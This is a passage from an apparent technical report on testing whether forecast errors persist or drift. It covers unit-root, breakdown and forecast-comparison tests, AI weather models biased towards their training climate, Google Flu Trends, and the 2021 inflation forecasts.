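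For the twelve errors, the estimate of γ is −0.40 and the Dickey-Fuller statistic, without extra lags, is −1.5, so the test does not reject a unit root. The KPSS statistic is 0.82 with a bandwidth of 1, 0.52 with 2 and 0.40 with 3, so whether the test rejects stationarity depends on the bandwidth chosen. With a bandwidth of 1 or 2, the results of both tests are consistent with a random walk.

These errors contain no random walk, though. Subtracting each half's own average changes the Dickey-Fuller statistic to −6.0 and the KPSS statistic to 0.04, both typical of stationary errors. The Dickey-Fuller equation allows for only one average level, so a location shift that moves the errors to a new level for good looks like evidence that shocks don't fade. Unlike in a random walk, only one shock in this series persisted, and the others vanished within a period.

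The remedy is to allow for a break in the test. If the analyst chooses the break date by looking at the data, the test needs a stricter threshold, because almost any wandering series can look stable on either side of a date chosen this way.

Running both the Dickey-Fuller and KPSS tests can give four results. If only Dickey-Fuller rejects its null hypothesis, the errors are probably stationary. If only KPSS rejects, they may have a unit root or a break. If both reject, a break or long memory is a likely cause. If neither rejects, the record is too short to tell, which is common with forecast errors.

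### Has the forecaster become worse than its own record?

Persistence tests can miss a forecaster that simply gets worse. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, compare the errors after a model's estimation period with those inside it. They define the surprise loss as the loss on a new forecast, for instance its squared error, minus the average loss over the estimation period. The null hypothesis is that surprise losses average zero. The statistic is

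√n × (average surprise loss) / σ

where n is the number of new forecasts and σ is a standard deviation that allows for autocorrelation and for uncertainty in the comparison period. A value above 1.64 signals a breakdown.

If the first six invented errors come from the estimation period and the last six are new, the mean squared error rises from 0.05 to 1.05. The average surprise loss is 1.0 and the statistic is about 4.0. Six errors on each side are far too few for the threshold to be reliable, but the test detects the change that looked like persistence in the other tests. Yamamoto (2018) and a co-author show that this tests for a single change in the average loss at a known date if the model is estimated only once. They recommend not re-estimating the model during the test, because that lets the new conditions affect the comparison period. A frozen AI forecaster already meets this requirement.

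A model fits its estimation data better than new data even in an unchanging world. In Giacomini and Rossi's formula for a linear model with k coefficients and m observations, this adds about 2k/m times the noise variance to the average surprise loss. With five coefficients and fifty observations, the addition is 20% of the noise variance, and they suggest subtracting it. The formula doesn't apply to a neural network with more parameters than observations, which may fit its training data almost perfectly. For such a model, it is safer to compare new errors with errors from a period that its developers held out of training.

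The breakdown test cannot show why the loss rose. Squared error can grow because the model has a new bias or because the world has become noisier, and extra noise leaves the best point forecast unchanged. Giacomini and Rossi therefore warn that a breakdown does not by itself mean the model needs replacing. The test also cannot detect a bias that was just as large during the estimation period, because the loss has not changed.

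Tests for changes in a model's parameters don't show whether its forecasts have become less accurate. Rossi explains that changes in several parameters can cancel out and leave the forecasts as accurate as before, and that accuracy can fall while every parameter stays fixed if the predictors become more variable. In one of Giacomini and Rossi's simulations, the predictor was the actual American unemployment rate and its link to the outcome never changed. A standard test for shifting parameters wrongly found a change every time, but the breakdown test gave false positives at about the intended rate.

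Tests that average loss over a long period can also miss short failures. *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (Casini, 2018) gives the example of a method that works well until 2007, does badly until 2012 and then recovers. If the test period is half of a long record, it may include enough good years to make the average loss look normal. Casini's test instead divides the new forecasts into short blocks and uses the largest change in loss between them.

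### Comparing two forecasters

As with the Norwegian weather forecasts, a second forecaster helps reveal whether a period was simply hard to forecast. In 1995 Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the standard test for comparing two forecasters on the same targets. For each date, the analyst calculates the loss differential d(t), the first forecaster's loss minus the second's. The null hypothesis is that it averages zero, and the statistic is

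√T × (average of d) / σ

where T is the number of dates and σ² is the long-run variance of d. Beyond ±1.96, the test rejects equal accuracy. Since the comparison is only relative, two forecasters that deteriorate together can pass it forever.

The test assumes that the loss differential is not strongly persistent. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) studied what happens when it is. In the paper's simulations, the outcome was a constant plus a predictor plus noise. One forecaster left out the constant, so it had a constant bias. The other left out the predictor, so its errors lasted as long as the predictor's swings.

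Coroneo and Iacone first set the constant so that the two forecasters were equally accurate. They then set it so that the biased one had the lower mean squared error, by as much as the variance of the noise. They ran each setting 10,000 times. The table gives the share of runs in which the test rejected equal accuracy, with a bandwidth of 3 for 50 periods and 4 for 100. In the first column, 0 means that the predictor's values are independent, and 0.95 means that 95% of each value carries over to the next.

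| Persistence of the predictor | Equally accurate, 50 periods | Equally accurate, 100 periods | One better, 50 periods | One better, 100 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 87% | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 5% | 55% | 87% |
| 0.75 | 12% | 10% | 20% | 34% |
| 0.9 | 31% | 26% | 26% | 22% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 45% | 47% | 41% |

A well-behaved test would reject about 5% of the time in the two "equally accurate" columns and much more often in the other two, as this test does when persistence is low. At a persistence of 0.75, it has lost most of its power. At 0.9, it rejects slightly more often when the forecasters are equally good than when one is better, so a rejection is no evidence of a difference. Longer bandwidths reduce false alarms but also reduce power. The test fails because the average of a very persistent series hardly settles down as data accumulate. Coroneo and Iacone prove that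 near a unit root the statistic behaves the same way whether or not the true difference is zero.

They then applied the test to real forecasts of euro-area inflation over the 44 quarters from 2010 to 2020. They compared a constant forecast of 2%, the central bank's target, with a simple model that forecast from the latest inflation rate and re-estimated its coefficients over a rolling ten-year window. The constant is an extreme case of a frozen forecaster, and its errors are exactly as persistent as inflation itself. One quarter ahead, the constant's errors averaged −0.77 and had a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.93, compared with −0.06 and 0.28 for the model.

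The Dickey-Fuller test did not reject a unit root in the constant forecast's errors (statistic −0.73). For the model's errors, it rejected a unit root one quarter ahead (−4.9) but not at any horizon from two to eight quarters (−1.6 to −2.4). Coroneo and Iacone attribute the model's longer-horizon results to the test's low power, because its errors' autocorrelations faded fairly quickly. Overlap between forecast periods also plausibly explains much of the persistence at those horizons.

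The constant forecast's mean squared error one quarter ahead was 1.42, against 0.135 for the model, but the Diebold-Mariano test did not reject equal accuracy at the 5% level in the two most cautious settings of one version of the test. The most cautious setting of another version did reject it one quarter ahead, but not at longer horizons. The loss differential was so persistent that the Dickey-Fuller test could not reject a unit root in it. Proving that a good forecaster beats a bad one can thus be harder than proving that it beats a nearly equal one, because the bad one's persistent errors obscure the difference in accuracy. Coroneo and Iacone recommend first testing the loss differential for a unit root, as a warning of this problem.

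The Diebold-Mariano test is least reliable when errors persist. This is the case of most interest in studying drift, because a frozen model's errors tend to persist once it has fallen behind the world.

### When the better forecaster changes

One model may be better in one decade and worse in the next, and the average loss differential can then be near zero. Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, proposed the fluctuation test for this. It calculates a Diebold-Mariano statistic in a window of k periods, moves the window along the record, and keeps the largest value:

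largest over all windows of | (sum of d in the window) / (σ√k) |

The null hypothesis is that the two forecasters are equally accurate at every date. The threshold is higher than 1.96 because the largest of many statistics will often be big by chance. The one-time reversal test suits a single sudden switch in which forecaster is more accurate, and it can estimate when the switch happened.

Rossi used the fluctuation test to compare two models' monthly forecasts of the exchange rate between the pound and the dollar. One model assumed no change, and the other used the gap between British and American interest rates. Over the whole record since 1973, their mean squared errors were almost the same, 0.0245 and 0.0249. The test showed that the interest-rate model had been better in the mid-1980s but not afterwards.

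The result depends on the window length. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (Iacone, Rossini and Viselli, 2024) reports that windows of a tenth of the record tend to produce false alarms, and that longer ones have less power. Each run also covers only one window length and one horizon. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) addresses this limit by searching over intervals and horizons jointly.

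A single enormous shock can keep both the fluctuation test and the Diebold-Mariano test from detecting a difference in accuracy between two forecasts. Suppose the loss differential is 0 on all but one of T dates, when it is X. Its average is X/T and its standard deviation is about X/√T, so the Diebold-Mariano statistic is about 1 however large X is, which is too small to reject equal accuracy. In practice, Iacone and colleagues found that professional forecasters' estimates of current-quarter American GDP were significantly better than a naive benchmark when the pandemic quarters were left out, but not when they were included.

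They recommend evaluating quarters with a shock separately. If the date of the shock is known in advance, the analyst can compare the loss differential in that period with those in ordinary periods, and reject the null hypothesis if the shock period's differential is more extreme than 95% of the others. The test needs at least twenty ordinary periods.

### Questions with yes or no answers

When a forecaster gives a probability for a yes-or-no event, its error can take only two values. If the forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 20% chance happen 20% of the time, the error for a forecast of p averages zero and has a variance of p(1 − p). This variance is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.09 at p = 0.9, so even an ideal forecaster's errors are not stationary if its questions get easier.

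To test whether errors persist, an analyst must first put them in order, preferably by the date each question is due to resolve, because that is when the state of the world determines the answer. Ordering by the actual date of resolution can mislead. A question such as "Will the bill pass by 31 December?" may resolve as "yes" in March, but can usually resolve as "no" only at the deadline. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 such questions a 30% chance, and 30 resolve as "yes". In order of actual resolution, the record starts with 30 errors of +0.7 and ends with 70 errors of −0.3, which looks like a large shift even though the forecaster made no mistake.

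A forecast's error changes sign if "Will the bill pass?" becomes "Will the bill fail?", so an average error means little if the wording is arbitrary. One solution is to define "yes" as a change from the status quo for every question, so that a lasting positive error means the forecaster underestimates change. Tests based on losses such as the Brier score avoid the problem because the score is the same for both wordings.

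An analyst can average forecast errors by topic and by period, such as a quarter, keeping the horizon the same, and then test the resulting series for persistence. Individual questions are too noisy for a Ljung-Box test, and their order within a week is too arbitrary. Topics need separate averages because a forecaster may be too high on elections and too low on product launches, and these errors would cancel if combined. But testing ten independent topics at the 5% level gives about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

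The hardest problem is that questions can share a cause, as when a single ceasefire settles ten questions about a war. Suppose a forecaster gives 40 questions a 20% chance each, and 13 of the events happen instead of the expected 8. If the questions are independent, the standard deviation of the count is 2.5, so the excess of 5 is about two standard deviations, just enough to suggest bias. But if the questions come in four groups of ten, and errors within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times larger. The standard deviation is then 4.9, and the excess is only about one standard deviation. A simple safeguard is to treat each group's average error as one observation, which leaves four observations instead of 40.

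If two questions are open during the same months, one surprise can affect both, so their errors can be correlated without being persistent. Correlation between the errors of questions that were never open together is a better sign of persistence.

To test calibration, the analyst can run the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression of outcomes, coded 1 or 0, on the forecast probabilities, with standard errors that allow for unequal variances. A slope (β) below 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme. A unit-root test makes less sense for these forecasts because their errors must lie between −1 and 1 and so cannot wander without limit, though over a few years their averages may look much like a random walk.

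Coroneo and Iacone mention newer tests, designed for checking after every outcome, that make no assumption about how the loss differentials depend on one another but require them to be bounded. Many economic comparisons don't meet this requirement, but comparisons of Brier scores do, because the difference between two Brier scores on a question always lies between −1 and 1.

### How many periods does a usable test need?

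Which tests can show that errors persist depends on the size of the effect. The figures below are rough calculations of the record each test would need for an even chance of rejecting a false null hypothesis.

| Test | What it should detect | Periods needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-zero | Bias half the standard deviation of independent errors | 18 |
| Mean-zero | Bias a fifth of the standard deviation of independent errors | 100 |
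| Ljung-Box, one lag | Autocorrelation of 0.3 | 43 |
| Dickey-Fuller | Errors that carry over by half are not a unit root | 25 |
| Dickey-Fuller | Errors that carry over by nine tenths are not a unit root | 150 |

Raising the chance of detecting errors from 50% to 80% takes about twice as many periods for the mean-zero and Ljung-Box tests. If the errors persist, the mean-zero test needs several times more. In Giacomini and Rossi's simulations, the breakdown test was reliable with at least 100 observations in the estimation period and 100 new forecasts. With only 50 observations in the estimation period, it gave too many false alarms, though their correction for overfitting removed most of these. Coroneo and Iacone's results suggest that 50 periods can be enough for the Diebold-Mariano test if persistence is low and the difference in accuracy is large, but that even 100 are not enough if persistence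 is high.

A period here is a separate occasion, so a thousand questions that resolve in the same month count as one period. A daily weather forecast produces 365 errors a year, but neighbouring days share weather systems, and a slow climate trend may only show up across years. At one period a month, 43 periods take more than three and a half years and 150 take more than twelve, longer than any language model has been in use.

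The conventional 5% threshold is questionable when records are short. Chiu, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *A New Approach for Detecting Shifts in Forecast Accuracy*, argue that it puts most of the weight on avoiding false alarms and so leaves little power to detect a real breakdown. They propose choosing the threshold according to how much harm a missed breakdown would do. A central bank that uses a model to set interest rates might reasonably accept more false alarms to avoid relying on a failing model. The same trade-off between false alarms and missed breakdowns arises in live monitoring.

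## Do AI weather models fall behind a warming climate?

Weather offers the cleanest test of whether a forecasting model's errors drift after its training ends. Weather services issue global forecasts every day and learn the outcomes within days, so a few years yield thousands of errors at any one horizon. The climate is also warming slowly, and researchers can measure the warming independently of the forecasts. Almost all AI weather models learned from the same archive, ERA5, ECMWF's hour-by-hour reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940. It combines old observations with a single version of ECMWF's physics-based model.

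Each forecast starts from the current atmosphere, which already includes the warming so far. If the arithmetic of a shifted average also applies to neural networks, a model should lose a little of that warming at every step, so its forecasts should be slightly too cold after two days and more so after ten.

### Winters from an earlier decade

Landsberg and Barnes tested FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather, a Huawei model trained on data from 1979 to 2017. They compared forecasts of daily near-ground temperature with ERA5 for the five winters (December to February) from 2020 to 2025, over all land except Antarctica and Greenland. The table gives the average errors as outcome minus forecast, in kelvins (1 K is the same size as 1 °C), so a positive number means the forecasts were too cold.

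| | All days, 2 days ahead | All days, 9 days ahead | Hottest tenth, 9 days ahead | Coldest tenth, 9 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | +0.35 | +0.45 | +0.91 | about 0 |
| Pangu-Weather | +0.26 | +0.07 | +0.34 | −0.12 |

Landsberg and Barnes then searched ERA5 for the five-year span that best matched the forecasts. It was 15 to 20 years earlier than the forecast period, and 20 to 25 years earlier for the eastern United States. They suggest that errors were largest on the hottest days because the training data contained few days like them. In that data, examples at least as cold as today's coldest tenth were two to three times as common as examples at least as hot as today's hottest tenth.

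A forecast that repeated the temperature from nine days earlier showed no such lag. This is almost guaranteed, because over a 90-day winter about 90% of the days it draws on are also days it is forecasting. It is the r = 1 case from the earlier derivation, in which the forecast follows the outcomes one for one and so cannot fall behind, however large its error on a particular day.

The size of the lag is less certain than its existence. Pangu-Weather's bias shrank between day two and day nine, although in theory it should grow. The forecasts also started from the atmospheric estimate of the American weather service's Global Forecast System, but were compared with ERA5. If the two differ over winter land, some of the bias was there before the models ran. The nine-day repeat forecast cannot show this because it started from ERA5 itself. Expressing a bias in years also makes it sound large.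 If land warms by 0.02 K a year, a bias of 0.35 K from any cause looks like a lag of about 17 years. Still, a fixed difference in the starting data would not easily explain why the forecasts were so much worse on the hottest days than on the coldest.

The starting data cannot explain the result for ACE2, an AI climate model from the Allen Institute for AI. A climate model simulates decades of plausible weather rather than predicting individual days. Landsberg and Barnes started ACE2 from ERA5 conditions for January 1940, ran it to 2020, and examined 1996 to 2010, which its developers had left out of training. The simulated winters were 0.35 K too cold over land and again resembled those of 15 to 20 years earlier. ACE2 receives the carbon dioxide concentration as an input, and its training data included the warmer years from 2011 to 2019, but the average training year was about 1975. The bias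 was largest where warming had been fastest, which in winter was on the coldest days, and it was smaller in summer.

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI climate models from six groups under common rules. The groups trained their models on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2014, then simulated the atmosphere up to 2024 using real sea surface temperatures. The models reproduced the historical climate about as well as a conventional physics-based model, but some underestimated the warming trend. The organisers barred carbon dioxide as an input because it rises so steadily that a network can infer the date from it and memorise when particular events, such as large El Niños, took place.

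### The same models in 1955 and 2049

A stronger test is to run a model in a climate far from its training data. *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues, 2024) did this with Pangu-Weather, an early version of AIFS, and GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. Each model made a ten-day forecast from every day of 1955, 2023 and 2049, with the 2049 weather taken from a detailed physics-based climate simulation. The table shows the approximate average error in global temperature after ten days, again as outcome minus forecast.

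| | 1955 | 2023 | 2049 (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate compared with 2023 | 1.4 K colder | | 1.5 K warmer |
| AIFS | −0.3 K | about 0 | +0.4 K |
| GraphCast | −0.3 K | about 0 | about 0 |
| Pangu-Weather | +0.3 K | +0.3 K | +0.7 K |

AIFS behaved much as the theory predicts. It drifted warm in the colder climate and cold in the warmer one, which shrank the 1.5 K difference between them by about a quarter in ten days, or roughly 3% a day. Pangu-Weather had a constant cold bias in every climate, plus a further 0.4 K in 2049. GraphCast had zero net drift in 2049 only because its cooling over land cancelled its warming over the tropical oceans. Over land, all three models drifted most where the simulated warming was greatest.

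Even so, the typical size of the errors was about the same in 2049 as in 2023. This can happen because the bias is small compared with the ordinary uncertainty of a ten-day forecast. If such a forecast usually misses by 3 K, adding a bias of 0.4 K raises the usual miss only to 3.03 K. Someone who tracked only squared error would hardly notice the lag, even though it is clear in the average error.

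The three years used different reference data, and the 2049 outcomes are simulated. To check whether this affected the results, Rackow and colleagues repeated the test using only simulated weather, for 2020, 2025 and 2049. The strong cold bias appeared only in 2049, so the change of data source probably did not cause it.

Models don't always drift back towards their training climate, though. Amiramjadi, Roth and Nowack (2026), in *Architectural Sensitivity of AI Weather Prediction Models*, ran four models in the same three years. In 2049, GraphCast cooled, mainly over northern land in summer, but GenCast, which produces a range of possible forecasts, moved away from the training climate by growing too warm over the southern oceans. NeuralGCM, which combines a neural network with a solver for the physical equations, drifted least. Amiramjadi and colleagues also found that the typical error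 near the surface grew at much the same rate in all three climates, while the biases diverged.

### A model that stopped learning in 1968

Models in daily use are only a few years past the end of their training data. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026) created a much longer gap in *Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate*. They trained Aurora, a weather model with 1.3 billion parameters, only on ERA5 data from 1959 to 1968. They then froze it and ran forecasts twice a day from 1969 to 2022.

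The frozen model's mean squared error for temperature near the ground rose from about 0.30 K² in the early years to 0.37 K² in the late ones, so the typical error grew from 0.55 K to 0.61 K. Xiong and colleagues also measured how far each year's global temperature distribution had moved from that of 1959 to 1968. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. Years with larger distances tended to have larger errors, with a correlation of 0.84.

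That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because two series that both rise for half a century will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. The observations also changed over that time. Satellites began to observe the atmosphere in detail in the 1970s, and Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) point out in *AIFS-SUBS* that reanalyses such as ERA5 are noticeably worse for the years before. A model trained on the sparser record might do worse on the richer one even without any warming.

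The differences between variables help a little, because the correlation was strongest for the quantities that warming changes most directly. It was 0.87 for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, which lies about 5.5 km up and rises as the air below it warms and expands. It was between 0.40 and 0.58 for winds and only 0.06 for sea-level pressure. Xiong and colleagues add that pressure errors depend mostly on where weather systems are, which a worldwide distribution cannot capture.

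### Persistent errors and errors that move with the weather

Xiong and colleagues mainly aimed to correct the frozen model as outcomes arrived. They split each error into a part that persists at a given place, a part that depends on the current weather, and an unpredictable remainder.

For the part of the correction that depends on the weather, Xiong and colleagues focused on Aurora's final layers, which turn its internal representation back into temperatures, winds and pressures. They used the 1959 to 1968 data to calculate which changes to the weights in these layers would affect the forecast error most. In the later layers, 32 directions of change on the input side typically accounted for more than 90% of the sensitivity. They fixed up to 128 such directions per layer and let the system adjust only a small table of coefficients within them after each outcome. The coefficients act on the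 network's current internal state, so the correction for a stormy day differs from the one for a calm day.

A running memory at every grid point handles the persistent part. Once the outcome is known, the system takes the error that remains after the weather-dependent correction and updates the memory:

new memory = (1 − α) × old memory + α × latest remaining error

The chosen half-life determines α. With a half-life of seven days and one update a day, α is 0.094, so an error keeps half its weight after a week and a quarter after two. Midnight and noon forecasts have separate memories. A seven-day half-life worked best overall, but half-lives of one, 30 and 90 days raised the mean squared error by only 0.6% to 1.5%.

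The last piece is a gate, a number q between 0 and 1 for each variable:

final forecast = frozen forecast + weather-dependent correction + q × memory

Every gate starts at one half. After each outcome, the system compares the losses with and without the memory and moves the gate towards whichever did better. Xiong and colleagues prove that, if the learning rate suits the length of the record, the gate's average loss approaches that of always using the memory or never using it, whichever is better. For 54 years of forecasts the suitable rate is about 0.01, but they used 1, which makes the guarantee very loose, so the evidence for the gate is its measured performance.

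The next table shows how much the mean squared error of six-hour forecasts changed relative to the frozen model, averaged over 1969 to 2022.

| Variable | Persistent correction only | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature near the ground | −21% | −23% |
| Height of the 500 hPa surface | −56% | −59% |
| Temperature about 1.5 km up | −6% | −9% |
| Sea-level pressure | −16% | −19% |
| Winds (four measures) | +2% to +3% | −1% |

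For near-surface temperature, the simple memory of past errors achieved more than 90% of the gain. The full method held the mean squared error near 0.25 K² throughout, while the frozen model's error kept rising. Across 69 variables and horizons from six hours to three days, the full method's mean squared error was 4.2% lower than that of the best rival correction method. Running it over the 54 years took about 57 GPU-hours, a tenth of the compute needed to train Aurora once.

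For winds, the memory made forecasts worse. A wind error at a given place changes sign as weather systems pass, so last week's errors are little help in predicting today's. If errors were independent from day to day, adding a memory with a seven-day half-life would raise the mean squared error by α/(2 − α), or about 5%. The actual rise of 2% to 3% suggests that wind errors had a small persistent part, too small for the memory to offset the noise it added. The gates settled below one half for winds and moved close to 1 for temperature near the ground. Results for typhoons were similar to those for winds. For the 500 hPa height during Typhoon Haiyan in 2013, the weather-dependent correction removed 66% of the frozen model's squared error, and the memory added little or made the forecast worse.

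A memory of recent errors removes any lasting bias, including one that the model had from the start, so the improvement it brings does not measure how far the model has fallen behind the climate. The memory improved sea-level pressure forecasts by 16%, for example, even though their errors had almost no link to climate change.

These results describe an extreme case. The 23% rise in squared temperature error took 54 years, or about 0.4% a year if it was steady. Systems in daily use have typically been trained on four decades of much better data and are only a few years past their cutoff, so they should lose less accuracy from ageing alone than Aurora did. However, ten years of training data may have given Aurora errors that a better-trained model would not have, and the tests stopped at three days, too early for a drift like the one in AIFS to build up much. The correction also relied on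 having ERA5 values as soon as the forecast period ends, when they are not yet available.

### GraphCast's steady record

Other evidence suggests that the accuracy of short forecasts changes little as the climate warms. Sudharsan, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *UT-GraphCast Hindcast Dataset (1979–2024)*, started GraphCast forecasts from ERA5 data on every day of those 45 years. The error in the two-day forecasts of 500 hPa height showed no significant trend from 1980 to 2023, and forecasts beyond seven days improved slightly.

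Most of those years were in the training data, which Sudharsan and colleagues say ran to 2019. But they used the operational version of GraphCast, which Rackow and colleagues report was trained further on ECMWF data from 2016 to 2021. So 2022 and 2023 are the only years in the trend that the model was not trained on.

Fitting a straight line to a model's errors over time is also a poor way to detect a lag behind the warming climate. If the average climate built into the model is close to that of the middle of the record, its forecasts will be slightly too warm at the beginning and slightly too cold at the end. Squared errors would then be highest at both ends, and the fitted line could be flat. Improving observations may have hidden some loss of accuracy too, since forecasts that start from a better estimate of the atmosphere tend to be more accurate.

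*GraphCast* (2022) describes a more direct test, in which the model's developers trained four variants on data that began in 1979 and ended in 2017, 2018, 2019 or 2020, then tested all of them on 2021. The variant with data to 2020 forecast the 500 hPa height better than the one that stopped in 2017, although the older variant was still competitive with ECMWF's physics-based forecast. The developers suspect that the newest data helped the model capture recent trends. But each later variant also had more data in total, so the test can't separate the effect of newer data from the effect of more data. Comparisons between versions of AIFS have the same problem.

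Zhou (2025), in *Concept drift of simple forecast models*, avoided this problem by giving each model a decade of data. Zhou fitted simple linear rules for predicting the next day's sea-level pressure, once on the 1950s and once on the 2000s, and tested both on 2020 to 2024. The 1950s rules had errors only 0.09% larger than the 2000s rules when they used the pressure at a single place, and 0.25% larger when they also used the pressure around it. The difference was 3.1% for variations lasting more than six days, but there was no difference for variations of 2.5 to 6 days, the timescale of passing storms. The older data are less reliable, which could account for some of these differences. How storms move from one day to the next seems to have changed very little in sixty years, which would explain why two-day forecasts hold up well while slower biases build up.

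### From the archive to live data

Live forecasts cannot start from ERA5, because even its preliminary version arrives about five days late and the final one takes two to three months (Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2026, *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting*). They start instead from a weather service's current estimate of the atmosphere, which differs from ERA5 in ways unrelated to the climate. According to Schloer and colleagues, ECMWF made ERA5 with an older version of its model at a resolution of about 31 km. Its live estimates come from a much newer version at about 9 km that also treats the sea surface and sea ice differently.

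Seo and colleagues tested four frozen models, Aurora, FengWu, GraphCast and AIFS, with 24 forecasts spread over 2023. Errors were generally larger when the models started from the GFS estimate, or from one produced by the AI system HealDA, than when they started from ERA5. Checking forecasts against ERA5 favors those that start from it, and Seo and colleagues say the result reflects how well the starting data suit the models and does not show that ERA5 is more accurate.

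Changes in a frozen model's inputs can be mistaken for the effects of a warming climate. Weather services keep upgrading the systems that produce those inputs, and each upgrade can shift the model's errors overnight, as happened to the older AIFS. Warming would make the errors drift slowly, but several sudden shifts in the same direction over a few years are hard to tell from a slow drift.

The data used to check forecasts can also hide a bias. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) evaluates forecasts that start from ECMWF's live estimate of the atmosphere against later estimates from the same series. This is standard practice, but any error shared by the starting and later estimates does not show up in the score. Checking against independent measurements, such as those from weather stations, avoids this problem.

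Developers can prepare a model for live inputs by training it on them. Schloer and colleagues finished training AIFS-SUBS, which forecasts up to six weeks ahead, on a random mixture of ERA5 from 2015 to 2019 and live estimates from 2020 to 2024. The live estimates came from several versions of ECMWF's system, which should make the model less sensitive to the next upgrade. Their main test period, 2007 to 2011, cannot show whether the model gets worse as its training data age, because those data include years both before and after it. They also entered a version trained only on ERA5 in a live competition from August 2025 to February 2026, at least seven months after its training cutoff. Its forecasts for three and four weeks ahead scored slightly better than those of ECMWF's physics-based model.

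Seo and colleagues instead leave the forecasting model alone and adjust its starting point. Their method changes the estimate of the atmosphere six hours before the forecast begins, runs the model forward, and keeps the change whose result best fits observations. This removed much of the extra error from GFS and HealDA in the first days of the forecast. But the method uses observations from up to six hours after the forecast's official start, so a weather service would have to issue its forecasts later or give up some of the benefit.

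## What happened to forecast errors after sudden breaks?

The climate warms slowly, so a weather model loses little accuracy in the few years it is in use. Other changes happen within months. Two such cases are unusually well documented. The inputs to Google Flu Trends changed in meaning, and in 2021 American prices rose about twice as fast as most forecasters expected.

### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate flu levels in the United States from people's searches. The official figure is the percentage of doctor visits that involve flu-like symptoms. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes it about a week late and revises it for weeks afterwards. Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 past values of the CDC figure and kept 45 terms that had followed it closely. The service could then publish an estimate as soon as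 a week ended.

Google Flu Trends had so many candidate search terms and so few data points that some terms were bound to match flu cases only because they also peak in winter. The engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball by hand. The first version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside flu season. Google revised the model that year, then left it essentially unchanged until 2013 while feeding it new search data.

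From August 2011 to September 2013, Google Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. During the winter of 2012–13, they were at one point more than double the CDC's figure. Each week's error helped predict the next, and the size and direction of the errors varied with the time of year.

The most likely cause of the overestimates was a pair of changes to Google's search page. In June 2011 Google began suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes probably led more people to look up flu treatments or the difference between a cold and the flu, and the model would have counted these searches as extra flu. Searches of this kind rose and fell with the errors, but the evidence is circumstantial because Google never published the model's 45 search terms. News coverage may also have prompted healthy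 people to search in 2012–13, but the overestimates had begun more than a year earlier.

*Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, a follow-up to the best-known critique of the service, points to a second cause. The engineers chose not to use earlier CDC reports or the usual seasonal pattern, so the model had no recent outcomes with which to correct its estimates. Its errors averaged 0.486 percentage points, compared with 0.311 for a simple projection from earlier CDC reports and the time of year. Combining the two and adding Flu Trends' own recent errors reduced the average to 0.232, so the search data still held useful information after the break.

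Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, confirmed this with a fairer comparison, using the preliminary CDC figures available at the time instead of the final ones. Even without the 2012–13 season, Google's mean squared error was about 2.5 times that of the preliminary figures. They then fitted a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the CDC figure from the current Google estimate and the previous three weeks of both series. This reduced the mean squared error by 44% in four ordinary seasons and by 89% in 2012–13, from 5.75 to 0.62. The corrected error for 2012–13 was still more than twice that of any other season.

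Kandula and Shaman conclude that critics overstated the failure of Google Flu Trends, since Google had meant it to supplement official data. Google revised the model again in 2013 and 2014, but the last version was not clearly better. The company closed the service in 2015.

### Forecasts of American inflation in 2021

Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, collected the forecasts that economists and institutions made during 2021. Inflation that year averaged 6.93%, measured as an annualised monthly rate, which is how much prices would rise over a year if they kept rising at that month's pace. Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters averaged 3.89%, and those from the Blue Chip panel of business economists averaged 3.37%. The Cleveland Fed's estimate, which its staff update daily using oil and petrol prices, averaged 4.49%.

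| Month in 2021 | Actual inflation | Professional Forecasters | Blue Chip | Cleveland Fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 4.07% | 2.48% | 2.3% | 1.70% |
| May | 7.94% | 3.38% | 2.7% | 4.55% |
| August | 3.41% | 5.09% | 4.0% | 5.38% |
| November | 10.24% | 4.62% | 4.4% | 6.60% |

Stevanović warns of important differences in what these sources forecast. Federal Reserve policymakers, whose projections averaged 3.83%, forecast a different price index, which rose 5.96% on the same monthly measure. The Atlanta Fed, whose survey averaged 2.82%, asked firms about their own unit costs over the next twelve months.

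The Blue Chip panel was probably forecasting the rise in the average price level between 2020 and 2021, which was 4.7%, and almost certainly not 6.93%. By December its members knew nearly all of the year's inflation, yet they forecast 4.6%, and the averages of the ten highest and ten lowest forecasters were only 0.2 points apart. Measured against 4.7%, the panel's January forecast of 2.0% was 2.7 points too low, and its December forecast was 0.1 points too low.

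Forecasters revised slowly on either measure. The Blue Chip panel raised its forecast eleven times in a row. If forecasters use all available information, each revision should be as likely to go down as up, so the chance of eleven upward revisions would be about 1 in 2,000. But such runs are more common than that in years picked because they are famous for rising inflation. In June the forecast was still 3.3%, although annualised inflation had been 6.28% in March and 7.46% in April. Google searches for "inflation" and coverage of it in the *Wall Street Journal* also stayed flat until the May figures came out.

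### Why did the models predict about 3%?

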